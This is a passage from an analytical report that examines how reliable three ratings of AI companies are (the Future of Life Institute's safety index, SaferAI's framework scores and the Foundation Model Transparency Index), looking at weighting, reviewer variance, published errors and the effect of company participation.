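
The institute also rewrote the descriptions of the letter grades for Risk Assessment. In Summer 2025, reviewers graded a company on how confident they were that it would detect dangerous abilities in time. In Winter 2025, they graded it on the quality of its tests and whether it had serious harms under control. All seven companies graded in both editions scored higher in this domain the second time, by an average of 0.84 points. Some had done more to earn the increase, such as xAI, which had no relevant model card for Grok 3 but published one for Grok 4. Anthropic, however, rose from 2.5 to 3.18 even though it had no human uplift trial for its latest model. These trials measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, and reviewers had praised Anthropic in the previous edition for being the only company to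 run one.

### Meta and xAI: changes with a known cause

Meta's rise is easier to attribute to changes at the company. In December 2024 it had no published safety framework and scored 0.35 in that domain. By Summer 2025 it had published one and scored 1.5, and that gain accounts for 0.19 of its 0.41-point overall rise. Meta said little about testing its Llama 4 model beyond that it had tested for dangerous abilities. For Muse Spark, the model in the 2026 edition, it published its methods and results for chemical, biological and cyber risks. It also answered the survey, which it had skipped in both 2025 editions.

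Meta's overall score rose by 0.22 points in 2026, even though its Current Harms grade fell from D+ to D-. That edition introduced an indicator on safety incidents, and reviewers cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Meta may therefore have improved its safety practices by more than the rise in its overall score suggests.

xAI lost 0.52 points in the same edition. An obvious explanation is the scandal over Grok, which had generated sexual images of real people, including minors. But xAI had already scored only 0.57 in Current Harms in Winter 2025. Even a zero in that domain would have lowered its overall score by just 0.10. A company that already has an F has little left to lose, however badly it behaves.

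Most of xAI's fall came from other domains. Its Information Sharing score dropped from 2.20 to a D, which lowered its overall score by between 0.15 and 0.20. The Future of Life Institute notes that, for the first time since the Index began, xAI did not return the survey. This is a change in conduct, but it has little bearing on how safely xAI builds models.

### OpenAI: a lower grade for a fall of 0.03

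OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in Winter 2025 to 2.28 in Summer 2026, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute almost certainly rounds scores down when it assigns letter grades. The earlier editions give both a number and a letter for each domain, and all 126 pairs fit this rule, apart from one grade that the institute printed in two different versions.

Of the eight companies in both editions, only Anthropic's score changed less than OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 and Alibaba Cloud's by 0.11, but they kept their grades of C and D-. The institute's table shows a downward arrow for OpenAI but not for Google DeepMind or Alibaba Cloud.

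OpenAI could have lost its C+ without any change at the company if a new panel member was slightly stricter than a departing one. The governance scores in Winter 2025 are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests that five reviewers marked that domain. If one of the five changes a company's mark by a full grade, its overall score changes by 1/30, or 0.033, which is more than OpenAI lost. The scores for Current Harms look like averages of three marks, so the same change by one reviewer there would move the overall score by 1/18, or 0.056.

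A steady overall score can also hide larger changes in individual domains. Anthropic's overall score went from 2.67 to 2.66, but its letter grade changed in all six domains. It lost at least 0.48 points in Risk Assessment, and gains in other domains offset this. Its Safety Frameworks grade rose from C+ to B-, even though one reviewer in that edition complained that the company's retreat from a promise to pause development had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The rise may have been as small as 0.05 points, and reviewers liked other parts of the framework, but someone who saw only the two letters would conclude that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

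### DeepSeek: up by 0.65 and down by 0.55

DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months, then fell most of the way back. The last column gives the range covered by each Summer 2026 letter grade.

| Domain | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 0 | 1.00 | F (below 0.7) |
| Current Harms | 0.85 | 1.67 | D- (0.7 to 1.0) |
| Safety Frameworks | 0 | 0.55 | F (below 0.7) |
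| Existential Safety | 0 | 0 | F (below 0.7) |
| Governance and Accountability | 1.35 | 1.14 | F (below 0.7) |
| Information Sharing | 0 | 1.74 | D- (0.7 to 1.0) |
| Overall | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

Some of the rise reflects what the companies did. In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that DeepSeek's employees had begun speaking more openly about extreme risks and that the company had contributed to safety standards. Reviewers also gave Chinese companies credit for following national rules on labelling AI-generated content. These actions could explain much of the improvement in Information Sharing and some of the improvement in Current Harms.

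In the summer 2025 edition, every reviewer who marked Risk Assessment gave DeepSeek an F. In the winter edition the average was a D, but both editions assessed the same model, R1, and the institute found nothing to report under any of the six indicators in either. DeepSeek's score for safety frameworks also rose, from 0 to 0.55, although it had no published framework in either edition. Together, these two domains accounted for 0.26 of the 0.65-point rise in its overall score, and DeepSeek had published nothing new in either domain.

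Changes in method are a more likely cause. The Future of Life Institute admitted in Summer 2025 that its approach was "rather Western-centric" and might lower the scores of Chinese companies. For the next edition, it gave reviewers a structured summary of Chinese regulation and added Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. It also removed two one-off tests of how well models resist attacks, including one by the technology company Cisco, because it could not repeat them on newer models. DeepSeek had done particularly badly in such tests, so its Current Harms score could have improved without any change to R1.

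DeepSeek's 0.55-point fall in 2026 is harder to explain. Zeng stayed on the panel, and the institute kept the summary of Chinese regulation. DeepSeek's new model, V4, had poor benchmark results, and the institute recorded American allegations that the company had military ties, but both fall under Current Harms, where the lower mark accounts for at most 0.16 points of the loss. In governance, reviewers had almost no information about the company in either edition, yet its grade still went from D to F. In Risk Assessment, where the institute found no mention of biological or cyber tests for V4, the grade went back to F.

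### What happens when the weights change

The six domains count equally, but a reader might reasonably prefer other weights. For Summer 2026, outsiders can test the effect of other weights only with the letter grades. Anthropic's letter is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is at least as good as Meta's. Other weights could therefore reverse that order only by emphasizing domains where companies share a letter, since their scores may still differ. For example, someone who cared about almost nothing but Risk Assessment would put OpenAI first, because it is narrowly ahead of Anthropic and Google DeepMind there. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also share a letter in Current Harms and in Information Sharing, where either could be ahead by up to 0.3.

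Meta's lead over the companies below it is less secure, because Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both have a C- in Current Harms and Meta has a D-. Based on the letter values, though, Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta only if that domain made up about 40% of the total weight instead of a sixth.

Further down, the order depends on the weights. Someone interested mainly in catastrophic risk might leave out Current Harms, which includes privacy and watermarks. Averages of the letter values show the effect:

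| Company | All six domains | Without Current Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Without the Current Harms domain, xAI moves above both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Even with all six domains, Alibaba Cloud ranks ahead of Z.ai on letter grades, the reverse of the published order.

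These averages are rough because the letter grades omit the decimals. The published overall scores imply that xAI's other five domain scores total between 3.2 and 3.9, while Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's each total between 3.2 and 3.6. So xAI might overtake both companies, one or neither.

The headline finding that no company scored above a C+ also depends on the weights. If the institute left out Existential Safety, Anthropic's score would rise to between 2.85 and 2.93, which is a B-.

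### Which differences are large enough to trust

The scale goes up to 4.3, but no company has scored above 2.67 in any edition. Existential Safety has the narrowest range. Of the 30 grades the institute has given in that domain over the four editions, 19 were Fs and none was better than a D+. The whole industry may deserve these low grades, but they do little to distinguish one company from another. In Winter 2025, the best and worst Existential Safety scores were 1.22 points apart, compared with 2.89 in Information Sharing.

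A rough calculation suggests that two overall scores should differ by at least 0.28 or so before anyone relies on the gap. It assumes that reviewers' marks for a company typically differ from the panel's average by half a grade, after allowing for some reviewers being stricter with everyone. That figure is a guess. The decimals in the Winter 2025 edition suggest that three to six reviewers marked each domain. With panels of that size, chance differences between reviewers would typically shift the gap between two companies by about 0.14, and a gap twice that size would be unlikely to come from chance alone. The calculation ignores changes to the indicators and the scale.

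By that standard, Anthropic's lead is real. Anthropic was 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI in Summer 2026 and has never led the second-place company by less than 0.36. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is also real. It was 0.69 points in Summer 2026, and the same three companies have led under four different panels.

OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is less certain. It was 0.27 in Summer 2026, just under the threshold, and Google DeepMind was ahead in December 2024. OpenAI has led in the three editions since, and none of its letter grades in 2026 are worse than Google DeepMind's, so it probably belongs in second place. Meta's fourth place is well supported for 2026, with a lead of 0.44 over Z.ai, but a year earlier Meta was behind xAI.

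There is little reason to trust the order of the five companies below Meta. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are 0.01 apart, and every gap between adjacent companies is smaller than 0.28. The 0.55 gap between Z.ai and Mistral would pass the test, but DeepSeek's score changed by at least that much in each of the last two editions, and its conduct explains only part of each change.

Changes over time need more caution than comparisons within one edition, because a stricter panel or a reworded scale can shift many companies' grades at once. OpenAI's change of 0.03 is too small to mean anything. Even a change of half a point is weak evidence that a company has become safer or more dangerous, unless the grading sheets also show that the company did something differently.

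## SaferAI's ratings of published safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues report SaferAI's scores for the 12 companies that published a safety framework after the Seoul summit. The scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. Unlike the Future of Life Institute, they publish every judgment, so anyone can recalculate the totals, try other weights and look for mistakes.

### From 65 criteria to a percentage

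The method divides a good framework into 65 criteria in four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total.

| Dimension | Criteria | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 9 | Known dangers, the search for unknown ones, step-by-step models of how harm could happen |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 15 | How much risk is acceptable, and the thresholds that trigger safeguards |
| Risk treatment | 21 | Security, safeguards against misuse and loss of control, continued testing |
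| Risk governance | 20 | Who decides, who can object, audits, board oversight, culture |

A scorer reads the framework and gives the company 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 10% means the framework barely acknowledges the criterion, 50% means it covers the criterion with important gaps, and 90% means the coverage is comprehensive. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because Stelling and colleagues think it takes more precision to distinguish no mention from a bare mention. Firm commitments score higher than discretionary ones. Stelling and colleagues publish all 780 scores (12 companies on 65 criteria) with their reasons and the relevant quotations from the frameworks.

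The weights within each dimension vary a lot. How well a framework covers the dangers known from the research literature counts for 5% of the total, while a promise not to interfere with outside testers' reports counts for 0.19%. Stelling and colleagues based the weights on how important they think each criterion is for managing risk.

A high score shows that a framework has the right parts, but those parts may be poor. For example, a company gets credit for defining the level of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards, even if that level is too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It can also get credit for promising an outside audit and then hire an auditor who lacks the expertise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect either problem.

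### Risk tolerance at Meta and Google DeepMind

Five criteria concern risk tolerance, the largest amount of risk that a company is willing to accept. The marks for Meta and Google DeepMind show how the scoring works.

| Criterion | Share of the risk tolerance score | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the tolerance for every risk, at least in words | 26.4% | 75% | 10% |
| Attaches probabilities to it | 26.4% | 10% | 0% |
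| States it as severity multiplied by probability | 26.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Consults the public or regulators about it | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Justifies departures from other industries' norms | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk tolerance score | | 22% | 4% |

Meta earned its 75% by listing, for each type of risk, the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind says its thresholds correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm", but it doesn't define those terms. It also declines to set acceptance criteria for misaligned models because it considers its thresholds for them still exploratory.

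The 75% score is debatable, and two careful scorers could reasonably differ by a step or two. A list of outcomes to prevent does not specify how likely an outcome would have to be before Meta stopped, which is the main thing a risk tolerance should establish. But SaferAI's checklist for this criterion explicitly allows a tolerance to be stated as a scenario.

Risk tolerance makes up 35% of its dimension and 8.75% of the overall score. It contributes 2.0 percentage points to Meta's overall score of 21% and 0.3 to Google DeepMind's 20%. That difference is larger than Meta's lead, so Meta ranks above Google DeepMind only because it describes its risk tolerance in more detail.

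### The results and the peer ceiling

The last column of this table averages the other three dimensions without governance.

| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 29.3% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 32.7% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 19.7% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 23.3% |
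| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 23.3% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 16.0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 16.7% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16.0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 13.0% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11.3% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 7.3% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8.0% |

The median score is 18%. When SaferAI released its July 2025 edition, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that AI companies were "nowhere near" strong risk management. That summary is fair, but the scores are low partly because of the standard SaferAI chose. SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, and describes the result as an aspirational benchmark.

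Some criteria require things that nobody in AI has yet written down. One requires a company to state its risk tolerance as a severity multiplied by a probability, for instance less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. All 12 companies scored 0% on this criterion. On nine criteria, which together make up about 13% of the total, no company scored above 10%. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that it is a third of the way to being safe, or that it would fail an inspection designed for AI companies.

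Stelling and colleagues calculate a "peer ceiling" to show what is achievable now. They take the best score any company got on each criterion and combine these scores using the usual weights. A company that adopted every leading practice would score 54%, three times the median. The ceiling is highest in governance, at 75%, probably because banks and airlines established long ago what risk committees and internal audits should do. It is lowest in risk analysis, at 39%.

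The ceiling may overstate what a leading developer could realistically promise. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies further from the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to make because they are under less pressure to carry them out.

The ceiling also shows how far a company could raise its score by copying other companies' text. OpenAI scores 0% on having a management-level risk committee, while G42 scores 90%. If OpenAI described such a committee as fully as G42 does, it would gain 1.4 points and overtake Anthropic. OpenAI would have to set up the committee, or at least say it had, but SaferAI could not check whether the committee ever stopped a release.

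### Who gives the marks

One researcher initially scored the 45 criteria on risk identification, analysis and treatment, and another scored those on governance. Two more researchers then checked all the scores for consistency across companies and sound reasoning. The team discussed the scores until disagreements were "minimal".

This is a sensible way to reach a considered score, but Stelling and colleagues report no measure of inter-rater agreement, and they publish only the final scores, so outsiders can't calculate one. Even the second pair of researchers did not score independently, because they were reviewing existing scores.

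One researcher scored governance and another scored the other three dimensions, which could also distort the ranking. Anthropic scores 14 points higher than OpenAI in governance but lower in the other three dimensions taken together, so first place depends on how the two researchers' marks combine. If the governance scorer used more of the scale than the other scorer, governance would influence the ranking more than its 25% weight suggests.

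In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) scored five companies on nearly identical criteria with the same weights. These older scores give some idea of how much judgments can vary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are the useful ones to compare, because Stelling and colleagues report that only Google DeepMind and xAI changed their frameworks during the assessment.

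| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers known risks, July 2025 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Covers known risks, Stelling and colleagues | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Explains which risks it leaves out, July 2025 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Explains which risks it leaves out, Stelling and colleagues | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| Risk identification as a whole, July 2025 | 28% | 27% | 33% |
| Risk identification as a whole, Stelling and colleagues | 26% | 32% | 23% |

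Only two of the six marks match, and the average difference is 15 points. The other four rose. The scores for risk modelling, which means describing step by step how a danger could lead to harm, must have fallen. Meta's went from an implied score of about 70% to 41%, and the company dropped from first to third of these three.

Six marks are a very small sample, and the detailed checklists may have changed along with the scorers' opinions. Still, the new marks on those two criteria added 3.25 points to OpenAI's total and 0.75 to Anthropic's. That 2.5-point difference is more than twice Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

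### How little it takes to change the order

Recalculating the totals from the 65 criteria gives Anthropic 34.5% and OpenAI 33.4%, a gap of 1.1 points. If governance is excluded, OpenAI leads by more than three points, as the results table shows. OpenAI would also lead if governance counted for less than about 18% of the total. Weighting all 65 criteria equally would instead widen Anthropic's lead to about four points, because nearly a third of them are about governance.

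Changing a single score can change which company ranks first, even if the weights stay the same. OpenAI's framework gives criteria for deciding which risks to track but doesn't explain why the risks it leaves out fail to meet them, and SaferAI gave it 50% for this. A score of 75% would have added 1.25 points to OpenAI's total and put it ahead of Anthropic.

Meta's lead over Google DeepMind is about 0.7 points before rounding. The effect of marking a company one 25-point step higher or lower depends heavily on the criterion:

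| Criterion | Share of total | Effect of a 25-point change on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the risks known from the literature | 5% | 1.25 |
| Publishes risk models for every risk | 4% | 1.00 |
| Will stop development if safeguards fall short | 3.25% | 0.81 |
| Names an owner for each risk | 1.56% | 0.39 |
| Shares information with other companies and governments | 0.42% | 0.10 |

If all 65 criteria had the same weight, a 25-point step on one criterion would move the total by 0.38 points, and three steps would close a one-point gap. Under the actual weights, a single step on a heavily weighted criterion can reverse the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. Meta scored 50% for its commitment to stop development. Stelling and colleagues call the commitment clear but note that it applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta could continue if another company's model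 were equally dangerous. A scorer who considered that exception more serious might have given 25%, which would have put Google DeepMind ahead.

Errors on different criteria partly cancel out, so the totals are more reliable than the individual marks. Suppose each mark is typically wrong by 10 points and the errors are independent. With SaferAI's weights, a company's total would then typically be wrong by 1.5 points, and the gap between two companies by 2.1. A reader would need to see a gap of about four points to be fairly sure that one framework is better than the other by SaferAI's criteria. The 10-point figure is a guess, though a cautious one given how much the older marks differed.

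On this basis, the companies fall into three groups. Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead of the rest, but their order is uncertain. Seven companies, from G42 to NVIDIA, are in the middle. Each is within about three points of the next, although G42 at the top is clearly ahead of xAI and NVIDIA at the bottom. Magic, Naver and Cohere come last. If a scorer consistently favoured or disliked a company, the errors would no longer be independent, and even these groups would be less certain.

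### Mistakes in the published figures

The paper gives the peer ceiling as 54% in the results and 51% in the discussion and conclusion. The four dimensions' ceilings average 54%. The 51% figure comes from using 28% for risk analysis, the best score any single company got in that dimension, instead of the 39% that the best practices would earn together.

Some of the published averages are also wrong, which affects the ranking more directly. NVIDIA got 10%, 0% and 10% on the three criteria about risk thresholds, yet the published average of those marks is 15%, higher than any of them. Meta's average should be 25%, but the paper gives 33%. The averages probably date from an earlier round of scoring. The mistake carries through to the total scores, and correcting it for every company cuts Meta's lead over Google DeepMind to about 0.4 points.

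Even that lead depends on Google DeepMind's score for checking whether safeguards keep working, which is 75% in the paper's main text but 50% in its table. The higher score would add 0.5 points, enough to put the company ahead of Meta once the averages are corrected. The 50% may well be the intended score, since Stelling and colleagues report lowering Google DeepMind's score on this criterion after the company weakened the wording of its framework.

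OpenAI's governance score also appears as both 35% and 39%. The individual marks support 35%, while 39% would put OpenAI level with Anthropic. Some of the written summaries are also out of date. The one for Google DeepMind praises its framework for naming several safety councils, but according to the paper's own account of the latest version, the company removed those names.

None of these slips moves a company by more than about a point. But the paper ranks companies that are a point apart.

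### From all public documents to frameworks alone

The first edition of SaferAI's ratings, in October 2024, covered everything a company had published, including model cards and research papers. The second, in July 2025, covered only safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework is a continuing commitment, whereas a paper or model card may describe something a company did only once. They also wanted to avoid favouring large companies that publish more, and they found model cards too inconsistent to compare, even between models from the same developer.

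The narrower scope makes the scoring more consistent but leaves out some real safety work. In 2022, Anthropic described having people search its models for unexpected dangers, which is called open-ended red-teaming. Its framework doesn't commit the company to continuing this practice, so Anthropic gets 0% for it. A mark of 50% for the internal part of this work would add 1.75 points to its total. OpenAI might gain too, because a model card for one of its earlier models described a similar search. The change probably hurts companies that publish a lot of research but short frameworks, and a rise or fall in a company's score between the first two editions is therefore weak evidence about the company.

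The totals have hardly changed since then. The July 2025 edition gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, according to a copy of TIME's article hosted by Longterm Wiki. In the paper, Anthropic and Meta are each one point lower, xAI is two points lower, and the others are unchanged.

Google DeepMind's score stayed at 20% even though the company revised its framework. The third version replaced a description of what the company would monitor after release with the general phrase "post-market monitoring". It also made updates to the company's safety arguments optional and allowed the company to weigh its risks against those its competitors were already taking. Stelling and colleagues lowered several marks as a result. Other parts of the new version must have received higher marks, such as its coverage of known risks, which is marked 75%, compared with 25% in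 the Future of Life Institute's earlier sheet.

xAI's revision shows the rating doing something useful. Its draft of February 2025 promised outside testing of safeguards and immediate notice to law enforcement in an emergency. The August version dropped the first promise and said only that the company "may" notify the police. The draft had also set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, which the final version left out. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. A rating based on exact wording can pick up this kind of retreat before there has been an accident.

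### Anthropic's third policy

Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. The company replaced that version in February 2026, after Stelling and colleagues finished their assessment. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, explains that the old policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The new policy removes the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem", since the overall danger depends on what several developers do and one that pauses by itself may fall behind.

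Anthropic's old policy scored 50% on the criterion about stopping development. If the new wording scored 10%, Anthropic would lose 1.3 points and, with nothing else changed, fall just behind OpenAI. At 25%, it would stay narrowly ahead.

Anyone scoring the new policy must also decide whether to count recommendations for the whole industry as Anthropic's commitments, a decision the old policy didn't require. Version 3 contains a table that matches levels of AI ability with the safeguards Anthropic thinks all developers should adopt, and lists the company's own plans separately. The table resembles the thresholds SaferAI looks for. If a scorer treated it as a commitment, Anthropic could gain points for thresholds in the same version in which it gave up its promise to act on them unilaterally.

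Anthropic had already made the choice of document harder in December 2025, when it published a second one, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Stelling and colleagues used the older policy because it was more comprehensive. That is reasonable for comparing promises, but a company with two frameworks could put its broadest promises in one and its most enforceable ones in the other.

### SaferAI's part in G42's framework

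SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and then ranked it third out of 12. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in notes to the method and the results, and at the top of their summary of G42.

Disclosure of SaferAI's help to G42 lets readers discount G42's score, but it doesn't show them by how much. The help could have affected the score even if SaferAI didn't favour G42 in the marking. G42 scored 90% for its risk committee and 90% for its annual outside audit. Advisers who think a good framework needs both will recommend them, and scorers who share that view will reward them.

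SaferAI doesn't appear to have scored G42 generously throughout. G42 got 17% for risk identification and 2% for safeguards against loss of control, and it would drop from third to fifth if governance were excluded. But G42 leads Meta by only about three points, so if the scorers overrated G42 by that much on average across the criteria, Meta should be third.

G42's framework also raises the standard for other companies, because it alone has the best score on three criteria. Without it, the peer ceiling would fall from 54% to about 52%. SaferAI could mostly fix this problem by having an outside reviewer score G42, or by publishing G42's scores but leaving it out of the ranking.

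## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: how much a score depends on taking part

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates AI developers on openness, not safety. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products are built on. A company's score is the number of facts, out of 100, that it has made public about its main model. The index's researchers have changed how they gather evidence from one edition to the next, so outsiders can estimate how many points a company gains by taking part in its own assessment.

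A company can earn a point by disclosing something unflattering. OpenAI gained one point between 2023 and 2024, and its only new disclosure was that it could not detect text written by GPT-4. Many of the indicators, such as those on data workers' pay and carbon emissions, also have little to do with severe risks. In 2025, ten of the 100 indicators were listed under risks and mitigations. OpenAI scored 7 on those ten, level with Anthropic and behind only IBM, but it came seventh of 13 on the whole index.

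### A hundred yes-or-no marks

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the paper on the first edition, sorts the indicators into three groups. The first covers the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, the second covers the model itself, and the third covers its distribution and use. Each indicator is worth one point. For example, a company gets a point for disclosing the size of its training data and another for having a public policy on retiring old models.

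For that edition, the researchers searched for public information on ten companies. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and then discussed their disagreements. They sent each company its scores with the reasons and gave it two weeks to object. Eight companies contested an average of 8.75 scores each and gained an average of 1.25 points.

When a disclosure deserved about half a point, the researchers usually rounded up. But a company has to state each fact explicitly. If it doesn't say who owns the hardware it trained on, it gets no point for that, even if it considers the answer obvious.

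### How closely the scorers agree

The two scorers gave the same mark 85.2% of the time in 2023, 85.3% in 2024 and 89.4% in 2025. With only two possible marks, though, even people who guess will often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.67 in 2023, which implies that the scorers would have agreed about 55% of the time by guessing and that they closed two-thirds of the gap between that and perfect agreement. For yes-or-no marks, kappa is usually close to Krippendorff's alpha, so 0.67 only just reaches the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. The later papers don't report kappa, but their agreement rates and average scores suggest about 0.70 for 2024 and 0.75 for 2025.

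In 2025 the two scorers disagreed on about 11 indicators per company. Some of those disagreements cancel out in the totals, so if neither scorer was more generous than the other, their totals for the same company would typically have differed by about three points.

Neither the Future of Life Institute nor SaferAI publishes comparable figures. However, the agreement is between members of the team that designed the index, who worked from the same evidence. It shows that they interpreted disclosures in much the same way, but not that they found everything a company had disclosed.

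### 2024: the same indicators, with reports from the companies

For the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept all 100 indicators and the standard for meeting each one. But instead of searching for the evidence themselves, they asked 19 companies to write reports covering every indicator, and 14 agreed. The average score rose from 37 to 58.

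About two-thirds of that 21-point rise came from information that the companies had never published before. The average company disclosed such information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to its score. The rest of the rise probably came from a different set of companies, newer models, and public information that the 2023 search had missed.

Some of the new disclosures were substantial. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days. Other points were easier to earn. Microsoft, Mistral and the group behind the coding model StarCoder said they used no outside data workers, and the published percentages imply that each received all seven data labour points for this answer.

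The researchers scored three companies on the same model in both years, which gives the clearest evidence of what a report can do:

| Company | Model | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | 25 | 75 |
| Meta | Llama 2 | 54 | 60 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 48 | 49 |

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, tripled its score with the same model and the same indicators. All three companies wrote reports, so taking part does not guarantee a higher score. Taking part lets a company earn points by disclosing more, which AI21 Labs did far more than OpenAI.

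AI21 Labs became more open, which is a success for an index of openness, and anyone can now read what it disclosed. But it had already released Jurassic-2 before the first edition, so its 50-point gain is not evidence that it built or tested the model more carefully.

Companies also chose which model to enter. Microsoft entered Phi-2, a small model that anyone can download. Bommasani and colleagues told companies to consider a model's cost, abilities and influence on society, but they admit a company could instead pick its most transparent model.

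### 2025: stricter indicators and fewer participants

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) changed both the indicators and the way they gathered evidence. They wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 old ones and kept nine unchanged. Some indicators became stricter. A company used to get a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. The average score fell to 41.

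The share of contacted companies that agreed to write reports also fell, from 74% to 30% (seven of 23) in a year, according to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy. Another said that this kind of transparency didn't suit a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses. Whether a company takes part may also depend on who asks. Anthropic and Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, but neither wrote a report for Stanford.

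The researchers wrote reports themselves for six companies that had not done so. Two of those six, Anthropic and DeepSeek, responded to the draft:

| How the company took part | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote its own report | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 | 54 |
| Responded to the researchers' report | Anthropic 46, DeepSeek 32 | 39 |
| Did neither | Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 18 |

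The six companies that didn't write their own reports averaged 25, which is 29 points less than the seven that did.

### Does effort earn points, or do open companies take part?

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. A company that writes its own report can include facts that no outsider could find, such as how it organises its staff. Companies that decline to write one may also be more secretive in general.

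In 2025, after seeing their draft scores, companies clarified, corrected or added information on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. This is the best evidence that effort raises a company's score. The average gain was about three times the typical difference between two scorers' totals, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points. In 2023, when companies could cite only information that was already public, they gained just 1.25 points by objecting to their scores. Most of the 2025 gain therefore probably came from new disclosures rather than from correcting scorers' mistakes.

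Companies that leave outsiders to write their reports can also lose points for information they have published. The researchers wrote six of the reports themselves, using an AI agent alongside their own search. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed, while the researchers found more than the agent for eight. They combined the results, but because each search missed so much, some information probably remains undiscovered. The agent ran on Claude 4, the model that the index was assessing for Anthropic, though the researchers checked its findings and set all the scores themselves.

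The evidence for the other explanation comes from six indicators that a company can meet only by releasing something public, such as the model's weights or its terms of use. Writing a report should make little difference to a company's score on these indicators, but companies that wrote their own reports still averaged 4.6 out of 6, compared with 3.5 for the others. All 13 companies scored on two of the indicators, so the whole difference comes from the other four. On those four, companies that wrote their own reports earned about 65% of the points and the others earned 38%, a gap of 27 percentage points that is almost as wide as the gap on the full index.

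This is only weak evidence that the companies that wrote reports were more open to begin with, because it rests on just four indicators. One extra point for one company would change the gap by about four percentage points.

Wan and colleagues also point out that on 59% of the 34 indicators about data, computing power and other resources, only companies that wrote their own reports scored. This is weaker support for the effort explanation than it looks, because IBM was the only company to score on all 34. OpenAI also wrote its own report but scored on three at most.

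Comparing the same companies over time gives some evidence of how much taking part matters. Seven companies wrote reports in both 2024 and 2025, and their scores fell by two points on average. Anthropic and Mistral, the other two companies in both editions, wrote reports only in 2024. Anthropic, which still responded to the draft in 2025, lost 5 points, while Mistral, which didn't, lost 37. However, Mistral had also switched from a model that anyone could download to a closed one, so it had become less open anyway.

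The 29-point gap probably reflects both the effect of taking part and how open the companies already were. Taking part seems to add 10 to 15 points to a typical participant's score, judging by the 14.2 points from new information in 2024 and the 9.7 from responses in 2025. It can add far more for a company that is willing to publish what it has kept private. Companies that refuse would probably gain less if they took part, because some of them have decided not to disclose more. That leaves roughly half of the gap to be explained by prior openness.

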